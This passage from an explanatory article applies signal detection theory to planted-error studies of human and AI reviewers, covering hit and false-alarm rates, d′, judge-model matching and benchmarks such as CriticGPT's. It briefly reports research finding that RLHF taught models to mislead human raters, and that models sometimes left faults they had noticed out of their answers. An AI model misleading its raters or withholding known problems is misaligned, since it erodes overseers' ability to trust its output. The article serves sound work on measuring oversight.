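# Signal detection analysis of hits, false alarms and nitpicks in error-detection studies

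## What planted-error studies measure and why catch rates alone mislead

A planted-error study tests how well a person or AI model, called the rater, finds mistakes. Researchers insert a mistake into a piece of work, such as a computer program, a summary or a scientific paper, and give the result to the rater. Because they planted the mistake, they know what the rater should find. The scoring comes from signal detection theory, a set of statistical methods for measuring how well an observer tells a signal from background noise. The theory grew out of work on radar and reached psychology in the 1950s. The standard reference is still David Green and John Swets's 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*.

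AI developers have a particular reason to run these studies. Many language models are trained partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers that rate well. If a rater approves an answer with a bug in it, training rewards the bug. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, treats people's capacity to judge output correctly as a fundamental limit on RLHF. That limit may tighten as training continues, since *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that RLHF raised people's approval of a model's answers but barely raised the share that were correct.

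Raters may notice less than one would hope. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI responses, then secretly swapped the pick in 200 trials. They found choice blindness, the failure to notice that the option credited to you is the one you rejected. Someone who can miss that swap can presumably also miss an off-by-one error, so a developer wants to know how many of the flawed answers that raters see go undetected.

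### A study from start to finish

Suppose a company pays contractors to review code that its model writes. Its engineers collect 200 short programs that they have tested and believe to be correct. One program takes ten percent off any order of 50 dollars or more. An engineer changes "50 or more" to "more than 50" and notes in the answer key that orders of exactly 50 dollars miss the discount. The program still runs and looks fine at a glance. The team plants one bug in each of 99 other programs and leaves the remaining 100 alone. McAleese and colleagues had contractors do much the same with answers from ChatGPT, and asked them to describe each inserted bug as if they had caught it in code review.

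The programs then go to the raters in shuffled order. In this example, a rater either flags each program as flawed or approves it. Studies differ in how much they tell raters beforehand. *EduPanel* (2026) tested whether 12 experts could spot wrong scores that an AI assistant had apparently given to teaching videos. The researchers warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong, but did not say that anyone had altered scores on purpose. The experts saw 26 planted errors, with 80 correct scores as the comparison.

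Each program in the example is an item, and the 100 untouched programs are clean items. "Clean" means only that nobody planted an error in them. They may still contain real bugs that the engineers overlooked, a problem discussed in a later section. If we ignore such bugs, every verdict has one of four outcomes.

| | Rater flags the program | Rater approves the program |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bug (100 programs) | Hit | Miss |
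| No planted bug (100 programs) | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate, or catch rate, is hits divided by the number of flawed items. The false-alarm rate is false alarms divided by the number of clean items. These two rates fully describe the rater's verdicts, because misses and correct rejections follow from them. A rater who catches 80 of the 100 bugs, for example, has missed 20. A study that reports only the hit rate can mislead because it leaves out how often the rater flagged clean items.

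### What the catch rate leaves out

In a study with 100 buggy programs and 100 clean ones, a rater who flags all 200 without reading them has a catch rate of 100 percent. Only the 100 false alarms show that the rater didn't distinguish buggy programs from clean ones, and a study without clean items can't measure false alarms. Similarly, a rater who flags 90 percent of the programs at random will catch about 90 of the bugs and wrongly flag about 90 of the clean programs.

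Some real raters catch nearly every planted error but also reject nearly all correct work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations, half of them correct and half with a planted violation of one of the user's requirements. In one condition, the model qwen3-next-80b rejected 96 percent of the correct recommendations. No model's catch rate fell below 94.7 percent in any condition, so this model would look excellent if judged by catch rate alone. Its catches were probably not luck, since 98 percent of catches across the five models named the requirement that the recommendation actually broke. But a company that used it to screen work would have nearly everything rejected, whether or not it contained an error.

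Studies that report only catches are still appearing. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran them through AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and made 512 comments, while the worst caught 30 and made 125. In general, the systems that caught more also commented more. The data can't show whether the top system is better at reading papers or just comments more, because every paper contained ten planted errors, leaving no clean papers for comparison, and nobody checked whether the several hundred comments that matched no planted error were right. Litvak lists the lack of false-positive data as a limitation. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors with 512 comments on high reasoning, but 66 with 704 comments when its reasoning mode was off, which hints that catches don't depend only on the number of comments.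 However, Litvak warns against reading anything into a gap of a few errors.

Controls can substantially change how a catch rate should be interpreted. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) reports tests of a system that decides whether to release or withhold an AI's answers to database questions. The researchers planted errors in answers labelled correct. For the kinds of error that depended on a language model's judgment, the system withheld 70 to 90 percent of the altered answers. But it had already withheld about a third to two-fifths of the unaltered answers, so much of the apparent detection reflected a general tendency to withhold.

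In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) design tests of how well people work with AI assistants, including tasks where the candidate corrects an AI's draft. They write that a test that scores only hits "rewards suspicion", and this focus on incentives seems right if anyone's pay or ranking depends on the score. Their remedy is to place true but surprising statements beside the false ones and penalize candidates who change a true one.

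Unlike the catch rate, plain accuracy (the share of all verdicts that are right) counts false alarms, but it doesn't separate skill from readiness to reject. When Chen and colleagues attached longer accounts of the checking supposedly done, the pooled accuracy of their overseer models fell from 0.80 to 0.70. The models still caught essentially every error. Their accuracy fell because they had become readier to reject, and all the extra rejections were of correct work.

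### Evidence and a threshold

Signal detection theory represents a rater's suspicion that a program is flawed as a single number. Flawed programs raise more suspicion on average, but a clean program with odd variable names may look suspicious, and a program with a well-hidden bug may look correct. When plotted, the suspicion levels for clean programs form one bell curve, and those for flawed programs form a second curve further to the right that overlaps the first.

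The rater turns suspicion into a verdict by using a threshold, called the criterion, flagging anything above it and approving anything below. The hit rate is the share of the flawed curve above the criterion, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the clean curve above it. Loosening the criterion moves it to the left, which raises both rates. To raise hits without raising false alarms, the rater needs curves that overlap less, which in practice means understanding the code better.

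Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give a numerical example. The noise curve (here, the clean programs) is centred at 0 and the signal curve (the flawed ones) at 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at 0.5, the observer has a hit rate of 93 percent and a false-alarm rate of 31 percent. Raising only the threshold, to 1.5, lowers the hit rate to 69 percent and the false-alarm rate to 7 percent. The catch rate falls by 24 points even though the observer's ability to tell the two kinds of program apart has not changed.

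Sensitivity is how far apart the curves are. Its standard index is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between their centres in standard deviations. (In medicine and machine learning, "sensitivity" usually means the hit rate, which is not the meaning used here.) The index c gives the position of the criterion, measured from the midpoint between the two centres.

Nobody can see the curves, but the two rates are enough to recover both numbers. The tool is the function z, which turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve: z(p) is the point with a share p of the curve below it. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. Write H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, and put the centre of the clean curve at 0. If a share F of that curve lies above the threshold, the threshold must sit at −z(F). If a share H of the flawed curve lies above it, the centre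 of the flawed curve must sit z(H) further to the right. Adding the two distances gives

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

and subtracting the midpoint, d′/2, from the threshold gives

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

A d′ of 0 means the rater cannot tell flawed from clean. The random flagger from before, with both rates at 0.90, has a d′ of 0. For the rater who flags everything, both z values are infinite, so the formula is undefined, but Stanislaw and Todorov note that most researchers assign a d′ of 0 in this case too. A negative c means the rater is quick to object, and a positive c means the rater is reluctant to.

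All of this assumes that both curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov call the second assumption particularly suspect, and a single pair of rates isn't enough to test either one. If the assumptions are wrong, d′ will change somewhat when the criterion changes. A later section compares d′ with the alternatives.

### Raters A and B

Of the 200 programs, Rater A flags 80 of the 100 flawed ones and 40 of the 100 clean ones. Rater B flags 60 of the flawed programs and 10 of the clean ones.

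| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.84 | −0.25 | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Rater B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 | −1.28 | 1.53 | 0.51 |

The catch rate ranks reviewer A first by 20 points, but d′ ranks reviewer B first. Judged by d′, A's lead comes from a looser criterion for flagging errors, and B is better at telling errors from correct code.

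This may look like a statistical trick, so it helps to ask what each rater would do with the other's criterion. Suppose B relaxed until 40 of the clean programs drew a flag, as they do with A. Holding B's d′ fixed, the formula gives a hit rate of 0.90, ten points above A's. Suppose instead that A tightened up until only 10 clean programs drew a flag. A's hit rate would fall to about 0.43, against B's 0.60. At either level of false alarms, B catches more. (These are predictions from the equal-width model. To check them, one would have to get the raters to actually change their thresholds.)

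If a missed bug does far more harm than a wasted second look, the company might still be better off with A's current verdicts than with B's. But it can ask B to be less forgiving, which is much easier than teaching A to recognize bugs.

The distinction also matters for diagnosing why catch rates fall. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Usually their criterion has moved, and the remedies that help with that would fail if their sensitivity had dropped. A company whose code reviewers catch fewer bugs in the afternoon can't tell from the catch rate alone whether the reviewers' criterion or their sensitivity has changed.

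### Which way round the signal runs

The formulas work for any choice of signal, and researchers choose different ones. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same two equations to the question of when language models should act, where a hit means that the model acts when it should. From here on, the signal is the error, so a hit is an objection to flawed work and a false alarm is an objection to sound work. Chen and colleagues use the same convention, but two other sources reverse it.

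Wen and colleagues define the "human false positive rate" as how often people judge an answer correct when it is wrong, which is a miss in the terms used here. In their programming task the rate rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent after RLHF, so the catch rate fell from 70.4 to 52.1 percent. A reader who took "false positive" to mean a false alarm would wrongly conclude that the raters had started objecting to good code. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a study of people who receive AI recommendations, defines a hit as accepting correct advice and a false alarm as accepting incorrect advice.

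| Source | Its term | What the rater did | Term used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | False positive | Approved a wrong answer | Miss |
| *Beyond AI advice* | Hit | Accepted correct advice | Correct rejection |
| *Beyond AI advice* | False alarm | Accepted incorrect advice | Miss |
| Chen and colleagues | False alarm | Rejected a correct recommendation | False alarm |

Swapping which items count as the signal does not change d′. The swap replaces H with 1 − F and F with 1 − H, and since z(1 − p) equals −z(p), the difference z(H) − z(F) stays the same. The criterion c keeps its size but changes sign, so a rater described as quick to object under one convention is described as equally reluctant to approve under the other. Some authors also leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, as Stanislaw and Todorov point out. Comparing values of c from two papers therefore requires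 checking which items each paper treats as the signal and whether its formula includes the minus sign.

### The critic's false claim and the rater's false objection

When a rater has help from a critic, a model that writes a critique of an item, the critic's mistakes can also be confused with the rater's false alarms. A critique usually contains several separate complaints, or claims. Suppose a critic wrongly claims that one of the untouched programs crashes when the list of orders is empty. The critic has invented a problem (a nitpick, which is true but trivial, is covered in its own section). If the rater believes the claim and flags the program, the rater has made a false alarm. If the rater runs the program on an empty list, sees it work and approves it, the verdict is a correct rejection, and the critic's mistake has taken up a few minutes of the rater's time.

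McAleese and colleagues worry that invented bugs could mislead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. But they also found that contractors who started from a model's critique commonly deleted some of its comments. So either the critic's rate of invention or the rater's rate of false alarms can be high while the other is low, and a study of assisted raters needs to report both. The two rates also have different denominators. A rater gives one verdict on each clean program, so 100 clean programs mean 100 chances for a false alarm, while a critic can make any number of claims about each program.

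Invented claims can also inflate the hit rate. The critic might make the same claim about the discount program, which contains the planted bug, and the rater might believe it and flag the program. This counts as a hit, even though neither of them noticed the bug, which affects customers who spend exactly 50 dollars.

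## Deciding whether a complaint catches the planted error

When a rater only flags or approves each program, any flag on a buggy program counts as a hit. But critics and human reviewers usually write complaints in their own words, so someone has to compare each complaint with the answer key and decide whether it describes the planted error. The hit rate depends heavily on how strict that comparison is.

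In the discount program, the planted bug makes orders of exactly 50 dollars miss the discount. Suppose five raters each make one complaint about the program.

| Complaint | Any objection | Right location | Right location and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program crashes on an empty list of orders (it doesn't) | Hit | Miss | Miss |
| The line that adds up prices drops the cents, so a 50-dollar order misses the discount (that line is fine) | Hit | Miss | Miss |
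| The 50 on the discount line should be a named constant | Hit | Hit | Miss |
| Something looks wrong with the discount line | Hit | Hit | Miss |
| The discount line leaves out orders of exactly 50 dollars | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| **Hit rate** | **100%** | **60%** | **20%** |

Counting any objection is reasonable if the company will use only the verdict, for example to keep bad answers out of training data, but it includes complaints that have nothing to do with the bug. The location rule is easy to automate by comparing line numbers, but it also counts a nitpick that happens to fall on the right line. Only the strictest rule matches what most people mean by finding a bug, and someone has to interpret both texts to apply it.

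Chen and colleagues call an objection that names the actual fault a "right-reason hit". In their restaurant task, if a user wanted a cheap place with good food and good service, and the assistant recommended an expensive one, the rejection had to mention the budget to count. Raters can pass this test by luck more easily than a request to explain a bug, since a rater who named one of the three requirements at random would be right a third of the time. A rater who named all three would always be right, so the rule works best when raters must give only one reason.

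If d′ is calculated using only right-reason hits, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate no longer measure the same behaviour. An unfounded complaint counts as an objection on a clean program but as a miss on a flawed one. If only 50 of Rater A's 80 hits named the planted bug, for example, the hit rate would fall to 0.50 and d′ would fall from 1.09 to 0.25. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating d′ from all rejections and reporting the right-reason share separately.

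### The CriticGPT study

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model, to write critiques of code. To test it, they had people judge whether a critique caught the planted bug. The contractors who inserted and described the bugs also ran an existing critic on the altered code, and were told to keep only bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts.

Contractors then saw four critiques of the same program side by side, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each. The form showed the recorded description of the bug and asked, "Did this critique point out the particular problem described just above?" Answers ran from 1 (definitely missed) through 4 (unsure) to 7 (definitely included). The researchers call this measure critique-bug inclusion. Other questions covered severe problems the critique missed, nitpicks, fake problems, conciseness and overall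 quality.

The researchers made sure that no contractor rated their own critiques in the evaluation. This was sensible, because contractors who rated their own critiques while producing training data typically rated them higher than independent raters did.

A rating on a seven-point scale needs a cutoff to become a yes or a no. Counting ratings of 5 or more as a yes will give a higher hit rate than counting only 7s. McAleese and colleagues also compared scores within each group of four critiques, which needs no cutoff. They did this because people rate more consistently within a comparison than across different ones.

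Contractors agreed with each other much more on critique-bug inclusion than on whether a critique was comprehensive, contained a nitpick or invented a problem. The researchers attribute this to the question being more objective. Given a description of the bug, a contractor mostly has to check whether the critique describes the same fault. Without one, the contractor may have to verify an obscure claim about an unfamiliar library, or notice a serious problem that no critique mentions.

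Contractors also agreed more often on which of two critiques was better overall when they had a reference bug. The bug description may not explain all of that improvement, since the programs with and without reference bugs came from different sets. Two contractors can also agree and both be wrong if they misread a description in the same way. McAleese and colleagues did not investigate bugs spread across many lines, where a short description might be harder to write and to match.

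### Matching by formula and by model

Reading every complaint is expensive, so many recent studies automate the step. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 Korean-language programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and gave each pairing of a complaint with an error a score:

$$\text{score} = L + 4k + t$$

Here L is 3 if the complaint cites the line with the error, 1 if it cites another line within five lines of it, and 0 otherwise. The variable k is the share of the answer key's keywords that appear in the complaint, and t is 1 if the complaint names the right type of error. A score of 2 or more counts as a match.

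The formula is closer to the location rule than it may look. The complaint about the named constant would score 3 for its line number alone. A complaint four lines away with a correctly guessed type would reach 2 without sharing any keywords, whereas a correct explanation that gave neither line nor type would need half the keywords to reach 2. Song notes that location alone is enough for a match and that nobody audited the matches by hand.

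Most of the newer studies use a language model as the judge instead. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) gave a judge model the correct program, the buggy one, the difference between them and the reviewer's explanation. The judge marked the fault as located, partly located, confused with another defect or not mentioned. Across 3,643 correct rejections of buggy programs, it marked 99.5 percent of explanations as locating the planted change. To test the judges, Farrag rewrote 30 good explanations so that they blamed an unchanged line, and the judges caught all 30. This is good evidence that the judges weren't crediting just any plausible explanation, but Farrag did not measure how well they agreed with people.

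Jin and Chen's earlier study, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), used many of the same programs but got much lower figures with a different rule. A judge compared each explanation with the benchmark's label for the type of bug, and by Farrag's account, 38 to 75 percent matched. Farrag tested newer models on a cleaned-up set of programs, so the rule can't explain the whole gap. But the rule can miss a correct explanation, because a reviewer can point to exactly the right change without using the benchmark's name for it.

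The choice of judge can matter as much as the wording of the rule. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) used 245 papers that their authors had withdrawn because of a real error rather than a planted one. An AI checker listed up to five problems per paper, and two judge models decided whether any was "exactly the same problem" as the one in the authors' withdrawal comment. When OpenAI's o3 was the checker, its hit rate was 80.4 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge and 50.2 percent with a second copy of o3 as judge. When both judges had to agree, the rate was 48.2 percent.

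Gemini seems to have been too lenient. In one case the checker had reported a missing factor in an unnumbered equation, while the authors' comment mentioned an error in equation 13. Gemini called it "extremely likely" that these were the same equation. The judges agreed on the best and worst checkers but not on the order in between. o4-mini came second under Gemini's judgments and tied for third under o3's. Zhang and Abernethy had no human experts to determine which judge was more accurate.

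Two studies compared their judges with people. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), two security PhD students labelled 50 findings without seeing the judge's decisions. They agreed with each other every time and with the judge on 48. In the other two cases, the judge rejected findings that the students considered matches. The researchers then checked every match the judge had accepted and found only one mistake.

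*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) used a judge model to match AI comments on code changes to comments that human reviewers had made. A blind relabelling of 30 of the judge's decisions agreed with it on 25, giving a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A second judge model agreed with the first on 78.7 percent of 127 comments. This agreement is respectable, but it leaves room for enough errors to change a hit rate noticeably.

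### How matcher errors bias the hit rate

Suppose a matcher wrongly accepts a share a of the complaints that miss the bug and wrongly rejects a share r of those that describe it. If each rater makes one complaint per program and the true hit rate is H, the study will report

$$H_{\text{reported}} = (1-r)H + a(1-H).$$

| True hit rate | Wrongly accepts 5% | Wrongly rejects 10% | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
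| 20% | 24% | 18% | 22% |
| 60% | 62% | 54% | 56% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 81% | 81.5% |

When both errors occur, weak raters look slightly better than they are and strong raters look worse. The gap between any two raters shrinks by 15 percent. If the researchers know a and r from a human check, they can correct the bias by subtracting a from the reported rate and dividing the result by 1 − a − r.

Overall agreement isn't enough for that correction. In the code-auditing study, the matcher wrongly rejected two of 50 findings, which gives 96 percent agreement. If 25 of the 50 were true matches, it rejected 8 percent of them, but if only 10 were, it rejected 20 percent. A study should report separately how often the matcher rejects true matches and how often it accepts false ones.

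False acceptances become much more serious when critics make many complaints, because each complaint is another chance for a mistaken match. If each wrong complaint has an independent 5 percent chance of being accepted, a critic that misses the bug but makes ten complaints will still get credit 40 percent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Assuming correct catches are always accepted, a critic that catches 30 percent of bugs and makes ten complaints per program would score about 58 percent. A critic that catches twice as many bugs but makes only one complaint per program would score just slightly higher, at 62 percent.

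The matcher can also miss more catches from some raters than from others. In Song's main comparison, one review by the model that had produced the material plus one by GPT-5.4 matched 56.7 percent of the planted errors, against 42.7 percent for two reviews by the first model. In one run, 20 of the first model's 30 reviews were in English while the keywords were in Korean, so part of the gap could come from the matcher. Song acknowledges that nobody measured this bias.

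### Hard cases

Some complaints cover two errors, such as "the discount line and the shipping line both use the wrong comparison". Song and Kumar allow each complaint to match at most one error, and each error to earn credit only once. This stops a critic from collecting several hits by making one sweeping remark or repeating itself, but it undercounts hits when a critic finds two errors and describes both in one sentence. Splitting such sentences into separate claims before matching would fix the undercount. McAleese and colleagues instead had contractors answer the inclusion question separately for each inserted bug, so a single critique could get credit for several.

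Researchers need to decide in advance how to score vague complaints. Jin and Chen distinguish explanations that never discuss the fault from those that mention a possible issue too ambiguously to match. Kumar uses a more practical test, in which a complaint matches only if it identifies a specific issue and leads to the same kind of code change as the human's comment. "Something looks wrong with the discount line" would fail this test. The answer key can also be vague. Zhang and Abernethy mention withdrawal comments that cite only "a crucial error in Lemma 2", which makes an exact match almost impossible to judge. Planted errors have an advantage here because whoever inserts the error can describe it precisely.

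The complaint about dropped cents correctly identifies the symptom, that a 50-dollar order misses the discount, but it gives the wrong cause, so a programmer who followed it would edit the wrong line. Kumar's rule would probably reject it. It might pass under the rule in Yang, He and Zhou (2026), *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, where human judges had to quote a passage raising the same concern "in the same direction" but accepted a different proposed fix. It is probably best to score symptom and cause separately, as both Farrag and Jin and Chen do. A company screening out bad answers can then give credit for the symptom alone, and one that wants repairs can require the cause.

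The phrase about direction also keeps praise from being scored as a catch. In the study by Yang and colleagues, one AI reviewer praised a file's folder structure, although a human had objected to the same structure because a folder did not exist. A matcher that looked only for shared words could have counted the two comments as agreeing.

Errors of omission are hard to locate because the missing material has no line of its own. If an engineer deletes the check for a negative price, one rater may point to the top of the function and another to the line where the price first matters. The answer key should accept any sensible location, or the study should drop the location requirement for these errors. In the four main conditions, Song's reviewers matched 14 to 21 percent of missing-functionality errors and 35 to 58 percent of factual errors. Some of that difference may come from the matcher.

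Raters seem to have trouble detecting omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports tests of model judges on AI-written clinical notes. In one design, the judges failed 84.0 percent of notes with a wrong statement, 9.6 percent of notes with something left out, and 8.9 percent of clean notes. These rates give a d′ of about 2.3 for wrong statements and 0.04 for omissions. A study that counted any objection as a hit would credit these judges with catching nearly a tenth of the omissions, even though they failed clean notes almost as often.

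## Measuring false alarms on clean work

If every item in a study is flawed, the false-alarm rate can't be measured, so d′ can't be calculated. If Rater A catches 80 percent of the bugs, d′ is 2.49 with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, 1.09 with a rate of 40 percent and 0 with a rate of 80 percent. Adding more buggy programs makes the estimate of the hit rate more precise but does not narrow the range of possible d′ values.

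Litvak's benchmark of 100 planted errors measures recall, the share of known errors that a system finds, but not precision, the share of the issues it flags that are correct. Litvak writes that experts would have to check every flagged issue by hand to measure precision.

The gap matters most for one of his main results, that pooling every system's output catches 93 errors, while the best single system catches 71. But the eleven systems on his leaderboard made 3,641 comments on ten papers, about 364 per paper before removing duplicates. Pooling can't lower the catch rate or the number of distinct false complaints. So the result shows that different systems miss different errors, but not that an author would be better off reading the pooled comments.

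### Why silence is hard to count

Verdicts on whole programs are easy to count, but open-ended review has no natural unit, because nobody can tell how many times the critic considered complaining and rightly didn't. Suppose a critic makes two false complaints, on different lines, about a clean program of 40 lines and 400 symbols. The false-alarm rate is 5 percent if every line counts as a chance to complain wrongly, and 0.5 percent if every symbol does. With a hit rate of 60 percent, the same complaints give a d′ of 1.90 when counted by line and 2.83 when counted by symbol.

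One solution is to treat each item as a single chance for a false alarm. *Sphinx* (2026), a benchmark for reviewing code changes, has 450 buggy and 50 bug-free changes in each of five programming languages, and the right response to a bug-free change is "No comment". Correct silences can then be counted, but a review with one bad comment counts the same as a review with ten. Researchers in radiology, where readers mark suspicious spots on scans, often count false marks per case instead (a later section covers their methods).

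### Three denominators

Suppose three critics review the 100 buggy and 100 clean programs, and each makes as many false claims about the buggy programs as about the clean ones.

| | Critic P | Critic Q | Critic R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean programs with a false claim | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| False claims on clean programs | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| False claims on all programs | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| Correct claims | 60 | 90 | 20 |
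| **Share of clean programs flagged** | **5%** | 20% | 15% |
| **False claims per clean program** | 0.30 | 0.20 | **0.15** |
| **False claims as a share of all claims** | 50% | **31%** | 60% |

Each critic is best on one measure. P rarely objects to a clean program, but makes six false claims when it does. R makes the fewest false claims, but it makes so few correct ones that most of its claims are wrong. Q makes more false claims than R, but also far more correct ones.

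A company that automatically rejects any program with a complaint should care about the share of clean programs that receive at least one. This is also the only one of the three measures that belongs in the formula for d′. If a programmer has to investigate every complaint, the number of false claims per program is a better guide to the wasted time. The programmer can use the share of claims that are false to judge how far to trust any one of them.

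The share of flags that are false also depends on how common errors are. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) reports tests of error detectors on synthetic data records, 15 percent of which were wrong. One detector flagged only 2.5 percent of the clean records, yet 16 percent of its flags were false. If only 1 percent of the records were wrong and the detector's hit and false alarm rates stayed the same, about 77 percent of its flags would be false. A later section covers how common errors are in real work.

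A false-alarm figure also applies only to the checks tested. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a tool for checking scientific manuscripts that caught 67 of 68 planted citation and cross-reference errors with no false positives. But when the full tool ran on real papers, a judge model classified 60 percent of its 379 findings as false. The result with no false positives came from simple text checks, while the false findings came mostly from searching databases for cited works.

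### Matched pairs

Clean and flawed items should differ only in the error. If the buggy programs are also longer or messier, a rater who dislikes long programs will appear to detect bugs. Matched pairs prevent this by using each item twice, once with the error and once without. The discount program would appear once with "50 or more" and once with "more than 50". A person who saw both versions might spot the change, so each human rater should see only one. A model can review both in separate sessions.

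*From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI reviewers of code security on pairs of code changes, one vulnerable and one clean. The clean version contains the complete fix and keeps the surrounding code the same. A reviewer that blocks anything that touches passwords or permissions will block both versions.

Pairing clean and flawed versions of the same work can reveal large differences between raters with similar catch rates. Farrag describes RTLReview-Bench, in which twelve models reviewed correct and buggy versions of hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5 percent of the buggy designs, but they rejected between 2 and 59 percent of the correct ones. A model that missed 3.5 percent of the buggy designs would have a d′ of 3.87 if it rejected 2 percent of the correct ones and 1.58 if it rejected 59 percent.

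### RPCBench

*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) reports the opposite pattern, few false alarms and many misses, in a test of whether models notice faulty premises in requests for recommendations. In the clean version of one pair, a user wants brunch on Sunday at ten and asks whether a certain restaurant will be open. In the corrupted version, the user says the restaurant is closed on Sundays and asks for alternatives, although the listing supplied to the model shows Sunday hours. Two models wrote the pairs and checked each other's work.

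The main benchmark has 4,623 corrupted requests and no clean ones. As a control, the researchers gave eleven models the clean and corrupted versions of 400 requests, which produced 4,400 responses to each set.

| | Model criticised the premise | Model did not |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted request | 2,176 (49.45%) | 2,224 |
| Clean request | 24 (0.55%) | 4,376 |

These rates give a d′ of about 2.5 and a c of about 1.3, which suggest that the models can distinguish the two kinds of request fairly well but have a strong bias against objecting. Such a bias is plausible because the user had asked for a recommendation and nobody had told the models to look for faults. The reasoning that some models write before answering also supports this interpretation. Across seven models, when a model identified a faulty premise in its reasoning, it left the problem out of its final answer 27 percent of the time.

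The pooled d′ combines very different hit rates, however. In the full benchmark, the models caught 77 percent of premises that the supplied information couldn't support, such as a limit on reading time when no reading times were listed, but only 10 percent of requests that left out something essential. If the false-alarm rate is the same for both, d′ is about 3.3 for the first kind and 1.3 for the second, so reluctance probably doesn't fully explain the misses.

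Pairing also shows which hits might be unrelated to the planted fault. In 2,158 pairs, or 49.05 percent, the model criticised the corrupted request and accepted the clean one. In the other 18 pairs with a hit, it criticised both, so it may have been reacting to something the two versions shared. This hardly matters with only 24 false alarms in total, but it would matter a great deal for a reviewer that rejected half of all correct work.

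### An audit of AI peer reviewers

In open-ended reviews of scientific papers, someone has to decide whether each complaint about a clean copy is true. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, did this for 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. They kept one clean copy of each paper and made three altered copies. Nearly all the altered copies had four planted errors, one each in the citations, the numbers, the mathematics and the general content.

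A model extracted the definite complaints from each review of a clean copy. Panels of models judged the complaints about citations and general content, Python code checked the numerical ones, and computer algebra checked the mathematical ones. These checks classified each complaint as a confirmed issue, a false positive or ambiguous.

The "false-positive rate" in this audit is the share of complaints about clean copies that the adjudicators judged clearly false. The formula for d′ needs the share of clean papers flagged, so this rate can't be used in it. The table gives results for eight of the twelve systems. Skepthical is the team's own reviewer.

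| System and prompt | Astrophysics: errors caught | Astrophysics: complaints judged false | Machine learning: errors caught | Machine learning: complaints judged false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9% | 7.0% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed | 37.3% | 5.6% | 51.1% | 22.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 36.7% | 1.0% | 43.9% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed | 53.3% | 5.2% | 72.2% | 11.5% |
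| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5% | 8.7% | 63.9% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed | 61.3% | 3.4% | 81.1% | 13.0% |
| Claude Code, detailed | 61.0% | 3.5% | 73.3% | 6.8% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 2.8% | 76.7% | 4.0% |

In machine learning, GPT-5.5 did worse with the detailed prompt when false alarms are measured per complaint, but better when they are measured per clean paper. With the one-sentence prompt, 12 of its 131 complaints were false (9.2 percent), compared with 9 of 69 (13.0 percent) with the detailed prompt. The number of false complaints per clean paper fell from 0.8 to 0.6. The percentage rose because the detailed prompt mostly removed complaints about general content, which were rarely wrong. With the detailed prompt, an author would have fewer false complaints to deal with, and the model also caught more of the planted errors.

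The share of complaints that were false also varied widely by type. Across the stronger systems, the adjudicators judged 3 percent of general complaints false, against 30 percent of mathematical complaints in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning. Mathematical complaints made up half of the false positives in both fields. But the computer-algebra check was Skepthical's own mathematics module, which may have favoured Skepthical's complaints.

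These rates are also less certain than the catch rates. The correlation between any two judge models was at least 0.90 when they decided whether a review had found a planted error, but between 0.32 and 0.58 when they decided whether a general complaint about a clean paper was false. Like the contractors who rated CriticGPT's critiques, the judges agreed much more when they had an answer key. The audit team did not compare the panel's decisions about clean papers with a person's.

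### When clean work has flaws

Skepthical made 106 complaints about the 15 clean astrophysics papers, and only about three were clearly false. Counting every complaint about a clean paper as a false alarm would make Skepthical look very inaccurate, even though it was one of the most accurate reviewers in the audit.

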